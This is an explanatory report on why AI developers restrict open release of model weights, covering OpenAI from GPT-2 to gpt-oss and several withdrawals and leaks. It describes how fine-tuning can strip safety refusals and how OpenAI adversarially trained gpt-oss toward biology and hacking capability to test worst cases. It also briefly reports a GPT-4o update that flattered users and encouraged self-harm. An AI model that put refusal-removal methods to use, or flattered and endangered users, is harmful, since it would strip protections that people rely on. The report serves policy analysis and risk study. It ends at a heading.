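# Why AI developers stop openly releasing model weights

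## What open release is and what counts as stopping

A large language model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights in small steps until the model predicts text well, and whatever the model has learned is stored in them. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run or alter the model without involving the company that made it.

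Most people never handle a model's weights but use hosted access, which means the model stays on the provider's servers and the user reaches it through an app or a programming interface (API) that connects it to other software. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. News reports often call such models "open source", but their developers usually keep the training data and code private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a model as fully open only if the weights, data and code are all released without restrictions on use.

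A download also comes with a licence. Two common ones, Apache 2.0 and MIT, come from ordinary software and permit almost anything. Others carry conditions, such as the modified MIT licence Moonshot wrote for Kimi K2, which requires very large commercial users to credit the model. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) gives the cut-off as more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Terms like these restrain companies with lawyers, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that they do little to stop criminals, who can ignore them.

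### Why publication cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and hoped that people switched to it.

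Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which puts off casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it and can post it elsewhere.

Much of a hosted model's safety comes from the provider, which runs separate programs to screen what users send and what the model returns, and can close the accounts of people who abuse the service. People who download the weights don't get these protections with them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user can leave it switched off. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its draft release rules around this difference. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's policy summary of 3 December 2026 required any model meant for open release to be tested without the service-side protections. The summary was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day.

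The weights do include trained behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can remove it. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a new and usually small set of examples, as a hospital might do to adapt a model to its own notes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. One skilled team can remove a model's refusals and post the result for everyone else. Refusals can also weaken by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data.

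This argument is easy to overstate. Hosted models also have weak safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues note that customers may be able to remove them through a provider's own fine-tuning service. Developers can also do more than train a model to refuse requests. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added later, though it may weaken some useful abilities. A user can still give the model the missing information while running it, but a model trained without that information is much safer to release than one that has learned it and only refuses to discuss it.

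A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. So when a company "stops" open release, the change begins with its next model, and its earlier open models stay in circulation.

### Degrees between closed and open

The idea of a scale goes back to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which sorted five years of releases into six levels of access.

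| Level | What outsiders get | Examples from Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, sometimes not even news that the model exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in steps | GPT-2, Stable Diffusion |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
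| Downloadable | The weights, with other components held back | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

Release becomes irreversible once people can download the weights. The developer can withdraw API access and everything above it in the table, provided nothing leaks. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion, an image generator, through hosted access in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

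Staged release is more a movement along the scale than a position on it, and Solaiman remarks that GPT-2, which was released in stages, might by now count as downloadable. The scale takes little account of licences. Solaiman puts BLOOM, a model from a research collective, at the fully open end, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it a step lower because its licence restricts use. People who are allowed to download a model may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) mainly argues that access also depends on resources and usability, and that few people own hardware that can run a trillion-parameter model.

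### Five kinds of retreat

A company that has always kept its weights private has nothing to retreat from. For the others, "stopping" covers five rather different things.

The mildest form of stopping is staged release, in which the developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and larger ones later, if at all. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. Some developers stage by audience. The Chinese company Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 before anyone else, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. During a staged release, outsiders cannot know whether the developer will complete it.

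A developer withholds its flagship when it offers its most capable model only through hosted access but keeps publishing the weights of lesser ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, found that several release their flagship on different terms from their other models. This kind of retreat is easy to miss by counting new open-weight models, because the number may keep rising.

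Licence tightening leaves the weights downloadable and adds limits on who may use them, for what, or at what price. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, an August 2026 essay, describes open-model builders experimenting with licences that claim a share of the revenue other firms earn from the models. A licence has tightened only if it is stricter than the same company's previous one, and in 2025 new licences were often looser. Alibaba restricted some Qwen 2.5 models to research but released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek moved from a restrictive licence for V3 to the MIT licence for R1.

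Withdrawal means taking weights down after publication. It does not remove existing copies, so in practice it affects people who had not yet downloaded the weights.

Full closure means that a developer releases no weights for any new model and offers only hosted access. Even this can be temporary. Meta went from its open-weight Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, then returned to releasing open weights.

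### Why companies publish weights at all

Open release needs some explanation because developers are giving away something expensive to make. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices, and the leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

The usual explanation is adoption. Meinhardt and colleagues describe Chinese developers as relying on indirect income, where a popular free model brings in users whom the company can steer towards paid services. This suits Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and whose Qwen models overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. It is much less clear whether it suits a start-up with no cloud business, and Meinhardt and colleagues call the long-term viability of these strategies uncertain.

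Recruitment is a less tangible motive for open release. Researchers want credibility among their peers, which open release can earn them. This should help developers hire, but *Beyond DeepSeek* gives evidence only that researchers want credibility, not that open release led to any hires.

Trust abroad matters most to Chinese firms. A foreign bank or ministry may be unwilling or forbidden to send its data to a server in China, but if it has the weights, it can run the model on its own machines.

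People disagree about whether a shortage of computing power motivates Chinese laboratories to release weights. US export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022, and a company without enough hardware to serve every user can still spread its influence by letting others run its model. An analyst made this case about Moonshot in Scientific American, but added that the controls do not fully explain the strategy. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, likewise see Chinese support for open weights as a deliberate response to scarce computing power. By contrast, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, calls the shortage a myth and argues that China has spare capacity. If shortage is the reason, developers should release fewer models openly as they get more chips, but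 otherwise more chips should change little.

Finally, a free model can weaken a rival's paid one by lowering the price customers will accept, but this is hard to sustain. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, from March 2026, doubts that many companies can do so when taking part properly costs billions of dollars, and argues that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models at all.

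Developers usually restrict release when one of these motives fades or when its benefits no longer cover the costs. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026, describes the second case. Chinese developers had far less money to spend than their American rivals and turned to closed models to earn revenue and attract investors. Smaller open models still helped them sell abroad but could not pay for the next generation of data centres.

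### Marginal risk

Arguments about whether a model is too dangerous to publish tend to depend on what the danger is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues supplied the standard term, marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. To estimate it, they ask an analyst to name the threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, show what risk open models add, consider how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and state the assumptions.

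Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models add considerable marginal risk of sexual images of real people being made without their consent. People made such images with Photoshop long before these models existed. But someone can fine-tune an open model on one particular person, a novice can then use the result, and the software runs on an ordinary laptop, where no provider can block it.

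The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large increase in total risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A company that defends a release by pointing to equally capable open models loses that defence once its rivals stop publishing and its own next model would be the strongest open model available. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits.

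### Telling a reason from a cause

In every case from GPT-2 onwards, explaining a developer's retreat from open release requires knowing the reason it gave publicly, the other pressures on it at the time, the form the retreat took, and what the developer did next.

A developer's stated reason is not enough to establish why it restricted release, even if that reason is sincere. Several motives often favour the same decision. Solaiman notes that developers may hold back training code and technical details "for competition, IP [intellectual property], and misuse reasons". If each of those would have been enough by itself, removing one would have changed nothing, and the company can announce whichever sounds best. A trigger is an event or condition after which a developer restricts release and without which it probably would not have done so then. Company announcements rarely offer evidence about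 what would have happened otherwise. A driver is a standing pressure, such as the need for revenue, that makes a restriction more likely over time without fixing its date.

The July 2026 dispute over open weights shows that motive alone can settle little. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that companies selling closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had never sought a ban, that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and that protection from competition had never been the goal. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but Anthropic would still benefit commercially from that scrutiny.

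Safety and revenue are especially hard to tell apart as motives, because withholding a flagship model could serve either. A provider's filters work reliably only on its own servers, where it can also charge for every query. What a company does after citing danger is better evidence of its motive than the announcement. Publishing its test results and releasing the weights once it has dealt with the problem is consistent with its explanation, while soon publishing a stronger model with no new safeguards is inconsistent with it. If the company keeps the model behind a paid API indefinitely and publishes no tests, the motive remains undetermined.

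## OpenAI: from the staged release of GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that encouraged its researchers to publish their work. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and declined to release it. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

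OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI reported that a good sample took a few tries, that only about half the samples were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI still worried that people could use such a model to produce harmful text in large volumes, including misleading news articles, online impersonations, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing messages.

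OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth the size of the full model, with a paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger weights. It knew that other laboratories could repeat the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says this time was for testing for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

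### Four sizes in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no timetable and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It first used the phrase "staged release" in May, when it released the second model. By November OpenAI was calling the staged release its original plan, but MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes it as a change of position.

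| Date in 2019 | Weights in the released model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample output from all four sizes; private access to the two larger models for research partners |
| August | 774 million | A six-month report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

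The November date comes from ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later revised these figures.

Between release stages, OpenAI had four outside groups study the models. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples by hand, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In its August post releasing the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI said that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

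Researchers at Cornell found that people gave text from the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small final increase, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. The increase from the 355-million to the 774-million model was more than three times as large, and OpenAI had already released the 774-million model in August. The full model looked safe to publish partly because a slightly weaker version was already public. When each release is compared only with the one before it, small increases in risk can add up.

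OpenAI also built a detector by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the kind of web text GPT-2 was trained on. It caught about 95% of the machine-written text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. On a million human-written posts, a detector that misjudges 5% would raise 50,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for one that misjudges 0.1%. Larger models' text was also harder to detect. OpenAI concluded that the detector was not enough on its own but published it for other researchers, conceding that this would also help people trying to evade it.

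Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and showed that it could then write propaganda for each. The findings about GPT-2's capabilities were mostly reasons to withhold the full model. But after nine months of looking, OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anybody was misusing the versions already released, although it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI gave this lack of evidence more weight and released the full model. It also noted that others had released larger language models since August, and said that it wanted to give the field an example of a completed staged release.

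### The Brown University replica

In August 2019, after the third stage but before OpenAI released the full model, a group at Brown University published the weights of its own 1.5-billion-weight copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had reproduced many of the results, using about $50,000 worth of computing. They rebuilt the training data from similar Reddit links, guessing at the cleaning steps OpenAI had not described, and their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard test sets.

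The two students who copied GPT-2 argued that OpenAI's delay worked only if the model was hard to copy, and that it was not. They were mostly right, though "two students and $50,000" understates what they needed. Google supplied the computing, and the code came largely from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers had withheld its largest version.

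OpenAI said in August that it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size language model. Hugging Face and the Grover team had openly adopted staged release. For about six months, groups that could have released a full-size model at any time held back. Then one capable group disagreed and released one. After that, withholding the official weights until November can't have prevented much.

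Cohen also told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, since large language models were the best tools for spotting text from similar models. OpenAI came to agree in part, and said it published the final weights to help people detect GPT-2's output.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many researchers thought the danger was a pretext. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, describes the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be holding it back to get media hype. OpenAI added to the suspicion by giving journalists early access under embargo, while Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, knew of no researchers who had seen the large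 model.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day have to decide what to do with far more powerful systems and had no precedents, so somebody had to create one. Some sceptics partly agreed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might give later projects an option they would not otherwise have considered. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, liked the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

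The staged release of GPT-2 could have been both a bid for publicity and a sincere precaution. OpenAI plainly enjoyed the attention, and its February 2019 post ends with a note that the company is hiring. But a pure stunt would not have needed nine months of partnerships, published results that were partly unfavourable, or the eventual release of the full model. Judged by what OpenAI did after citing danger, the GPT-2 release holds up well. The idea that it was a rehearsal for later releases is harder to believe, because OpenAI did not repeat the process with its next model, GPT-3.

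### GPT-3 and GPT-4 stay on OpenAI's servers

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and in June let customers use it through an API, but did not release the weights. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which could build the underlying model into its own products while everyone else had to use the API.

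When OpenAI launched its API, it gave three reasons for offering access this way instead of releasing the model's weights. The first was commercial, as selling access would help pay for its research. Second, the model was so big that only large companies could have run it themselves. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse of the API by changing or cutting off access.

OpenAI was under pressure to raise money before GPT-3. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, it set up a company that could take investment and pay capped returns, because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Both events happened during the staged release of GPT-2, and OpenAI still published the full model, so the need for money was not enough on its own to end open release. By mid-2020 OpenAI also had a model that customers would pay for, and it then gained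 a partner whose exclusive licence would have been worth much less if anyone could download the weights.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it no longer published even a description of how the model was built. The technical report left out the model's size, design, training data and training methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications." Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, but that safety would become more important as models grew more powerful.

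OpenAI's charter had already predicted in 2018 that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after others had matched it, since holding it back no longer protected anyone. By July 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a model of about GPT-3's size, and much better open models soon followed. OpenAI still did not publish GPT-3, which safety concerns can't easily explain. Revenue explains the decision for the first few years. After GPT-3 was obsolete, the likelier reasons are the Microsoft licence, a reluctance to expose methods, or lack of interest.

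Revenue therefore seems to have been OpenAI's main reason for withholding weights, and it would probably have been enough without the safety concern. It is harder to believe that the safety concern alone would have been enough for GPT-3, though less so for GPT-4. OpenAI still published weights for CLIP, which matches images with text, in 2021 and for the speech recogniser Whisper in 2022. It withheld the weights of its flagship language models, the part of its work that it sold.

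### The return in August 2025

At the end of January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the issue was not its top priority. Fortune (2025) connects his remark with the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had released its open-weight R1 model days earlier. On 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 (Reuters, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*).

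Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, cited customer demand. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, he said start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. After the launch, Altman told CNBC that without an American alternative, the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models. He said this was not the only factor, but it was a big one.

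DeepSeek's release may well have prompted OpenAI to return to open weights. OpenAI had heard requests for them for years, but it acted within weeks of DeepSeek showing that a free model could win over developers. Commercial pressure may not have been the only reason, because strong open models from China also reduced the added risk of releasing another one.

Altman postponed the release twice, first in June because an unexpected research result needed more time. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas before an irreversible release. Moonshot released Kimi K2 the same day. OpenAI's published safety tests include a comparison with Kimi K2, so OpenAI did at least some of this testing during the delay, though the timing also raises the suspicion that it wanted time to match a new rival. The delay lasted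 about three weeks, compared with nine months for GPT-2. Solaiman had written that research into a system's effects on society generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

OpenAI released the models on 5 August 2025 as gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. TechTarget's *Belatedly, OpenAI releases 2 new open weight models* said the larger one performed as well as o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI was already selling. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and kept its weights private. It could now compete for developers who wanted open weights without giving away the product that earned the most from its other customers.

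### Training the model to do its worst

Before gpt-oss, developers usually judged the safety of an open model by how often it refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to the risk after release, because users who download the model can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a different test, in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a nearly finished gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured how capable it had become.

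OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Further training covered biology, for which the model had access to a web browser, and the practice puzzles that security specialists solve in hacking competitions.

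OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models already available from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to estimate its marginal risk, the risk it would add beyond theirs.

Refusals fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. The altered model improved considerably in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and trailed it on the rest. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it was roughly level with o3 and about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. The extra training hardly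 improved its hacking, which remained worse than o3's. In simulated networks, every model tested failed every task unless it got hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the help with biology available from open models without advancing the frontier much, and OpenAI counted this as a reason to release it.

The comparison has flaws that could bias it in either direction. The researchers did not give the rival models the same hostile training, so those models' worst case was probably higher than their scores suggest, and gpt-oss's margin over them was probably smaller. Other flaws could make gpt-oss look safer than it is. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and a determined attacker might get further by giving the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and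 some gave noisy results. OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself, on a model it wanted to release, although SecureBio's involvement makes this slightly less of a concern.

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. This doesn't contradict the stronger results for filtering in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since reducing the amount of material on a subject is much milder than removing its dangerous parts. It does show that developers can filter training data with no visible effect, which should worry anybody who relies on filtering.

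Worst-case fine-tuning is a clearly better release test than counting refusals, because it measures the model an attacker would have. It also gives developers a result that could lead them to stop a release. Wallace and colleagues expected such a result eventually, because even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought safe release would then need new methods. They advised developers to weigh a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, because small increases in marginal risk add up.

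### What OpenAI has opened since

In October 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, two models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to check text against a safety policy that the user writes. They are useful to website moderators, but they are specialised tools and do not replace gpt-oss.

It is less clear whether a general-purpose successor exists. The latest entries in OpenAI's list of releases, up to early November 2026, are products such as GPT-6 in ChatGPT and GPT-6.1 Sol, which it sells through the API. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, from August 2026, reports the speed of the company's own chip on gpt-oss-120b, by then a year old. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI had no newer general-purpose open model, because engineers like to test on a model for which other people have published figures.

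OpenAI's flagship models have stayed closed throughout, and the safety case for keeping them closed has become much stronger. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this called for stronger safeguards, but a downloaded copy would lack any that run on the company's servers. That would be reason enough to withhold Astra's weights, but it cannot explain why OpenAI stopped releasing its flagships openly, because the company had already been withholding them for six years.

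## Releases withdrawn or cut back after misuse, leaks or public complaint

OpenAI held back GPT-2, and later Astra, to prevent harm it expected. Other developers have restricted or deleted a model after something had already gone wrong. If such incidents make developers stop releasing weights openly, a company's next release should be more restricted than its last, and the change should come soon after the incident. Deleting a model is alone weak evidence that a company has stopped, because it can publish another on the same terms a month later.

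### The LLaMA leak and Llama 2

In November 2022 Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts. It invented references and wrote papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut the demonstration down after three days of intense criticism, according to Goldman (2024) in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*. Meta released its next language models, LLaMA, in February 2023, but researchers had to apply for the weights and could not use them commercially. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed these restrictions on the reception of Galactica, when people "threw vitriol at our face".

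The Galactica affair probably strengthened Meta's existing habit of restricting access to its language models, rather than directly causing the tighter LLaMA release. Meta had already made researchers apply for OPT-175B, its largest language model of May 2022, six months before Galactica. In a statement to VICE, Meta described the LLaMA release as consistent with how it had shared earlier language models.

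About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where people could get them without going through Meta's application process. VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta defended its release strategy and sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, including GitHub, but the copies kept spreading. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later compared the attempt to contain the model to Swiss cheese.

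In June 2023 US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak of its LLaMA model (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, Hawley's office, 2023). They argued that Meta should have foreseen the leak and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. They asked whether Meta had changed its policies since the leak and whether it had considered offering researchers an API instead of the weights. The senators also praised open models for helping research and competition, and did not ask Meta to stop releasing them.

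Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, but VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that he reaffirmed an "open science-based approach" at a company meeting. On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission.

The leak came before Meta loosened its licence and may have helped cause the change. LeCun told Goldman that demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders, who began holding weekly calls about whether to open the next one. Some executives worried that Meta could never charge for a product it had given away, or that someone would use the model for hacking. But Meta was behind its rivals and hoped outside developers would help it catch up. It earned its money from advertising, so a free model did not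 undercut its main business. By the time it released Llama 2, Meta (2023) had counted more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA.

The senators may still have had some effect. With Llama 2, Meta published an account of its safety testing and an acceptable use policy, and it paid outsiders to attack the fine-tuned versions. The senators' letter had criticised LLaMA's thin documentation on this point. It is hard to say how much of this Meta would have done anyway for a commercial product.

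### Llama in Chinese military research

Llama 2's acceptable use policy banned military uses. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions under the People's Liberation Army, had built a military question-answering tool from an early Llama model. Goldman summarises this as China's army building military applications on Llama, which goes a little further than the evidence, because the research papers Reuters found do not show that any unit used the tool.

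Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI. Meta had no practical way to enforce the policy, since the researchers already had the weights and were outside the reach of American courts.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It later extended the offer to close US allies. Meta had probably started planning this before the report, because the announcement named many partners, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, but the report may have affected the timing or wording. Either way, Meta responded to a forbidden military use by permitting more military uses. It went on to publish the weights of Llama 3.3 in December 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, and didn't move to a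 closed flagship model until 2026, well over a year after the report.

### Four removals

Meta never had an official public copy of LLaMA to take down, but in four other cases the developer removed a model it had put online itself.

| Model | When the developer removed it | Reason it gave | What people could still download | Later open releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 (Microsoft) | April 2024, hours after release | Missed safety test | Copies posted by others | Phi-3, a week later |
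| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Runway) | August 2024, 22 months after release | None | Copies posted by others | Runway's main video models were already closed |
| VibeVoice text-to-speech (Microsoft) | September 2025, about ten days after release | Misuse | The smaller version, and copies of the larger | A new speech model in December 2025 |
| Gemma (Google) | November 2025, from one website only | Consumers were using a developers' tool | All the weights | FunctionGemma, December 2025 |

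Microsoft took down WizardLM-2, a language model from a team at Microsoft Research Asia. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* explains that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve models before publication and tests whether they will do things such as produce violent content. The team had skipped the toxicity test. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process.

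Several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 before Microsoft deleted it, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* found their copies reposted on GitHub and Hugging Face. The hosting company OctoAI had already begun offering the model to its customers and continued to do so, publishing the results of its own toxicity test. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* also describes the model as a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral had already published. Releasing WizardLM-2 therefore probably added little risk. Nobody had reported harm from the model, so the removal enforced an internal rule. Microsoft's other teams continued to publish weights.

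Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and soon withdrew it, citing actual misuse. The model turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with four different speakers, and such a tool can also produce fake recordings of real people. The project log in *VibeVoice* (2025), a copy kept by outside developers, records that Microsoft had removed the code and the models by 4 September and restored the page without the code a day later.

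Microsoft says on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but does not say what they had done. At first it said that it had disabled the page until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible", a condition it could never have met because people already had the weights. It later changed the notice to say simply that it had removed the speech code.

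Microsoft didn't apply even this restriction consistently. In 2026 it still offered the weights of the smaller VibeVoice model on its Hugging Face page, and other users had reposted the larger one. Microsoft also went on publishing weights for new models. In December 2025 it released a much smaller speech model for real-time use, and in January 2026 one that transcribes recordings. The December model came with ready-made voices, which makes it harder to imitate a particular person. Of the four cases, this is the only one where misuse may have changed the design of a later release.

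In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that a huge public collection of images used to train Stable Diffusion image generators contained links to child sexual abuse material. It advised hosting sites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face about eight months later and gave no reason. Other users soon uploaded copies to the same site. The Stanford findings are a plausible cause of the removal, but given the long delay and the lack of an explanation, Runway may instead have been following legal advice or clearing out old models. Runway had been selling closed video models since 2023, so the removal can't have caused its turn away from open release.

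At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try out its models. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and anyone could still download the weights. Google could have added a filter or a warning to AI Studio or the API, but not to the downloaded weights. Removing Gemma from AI Studio makes sense if the aim was to stop casual users from taking its answers as Google's own, but it did not stop the model from generating false allegations on other people's computers.

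All four removals were easy for the company. Its own page was no longer associated with the problem, and it didn't have to promise anything about the next model. The removals did little to stop people who were determined to get the weights, and a developer that knows this has little reason to expect a removal to do more than improve its publicity.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

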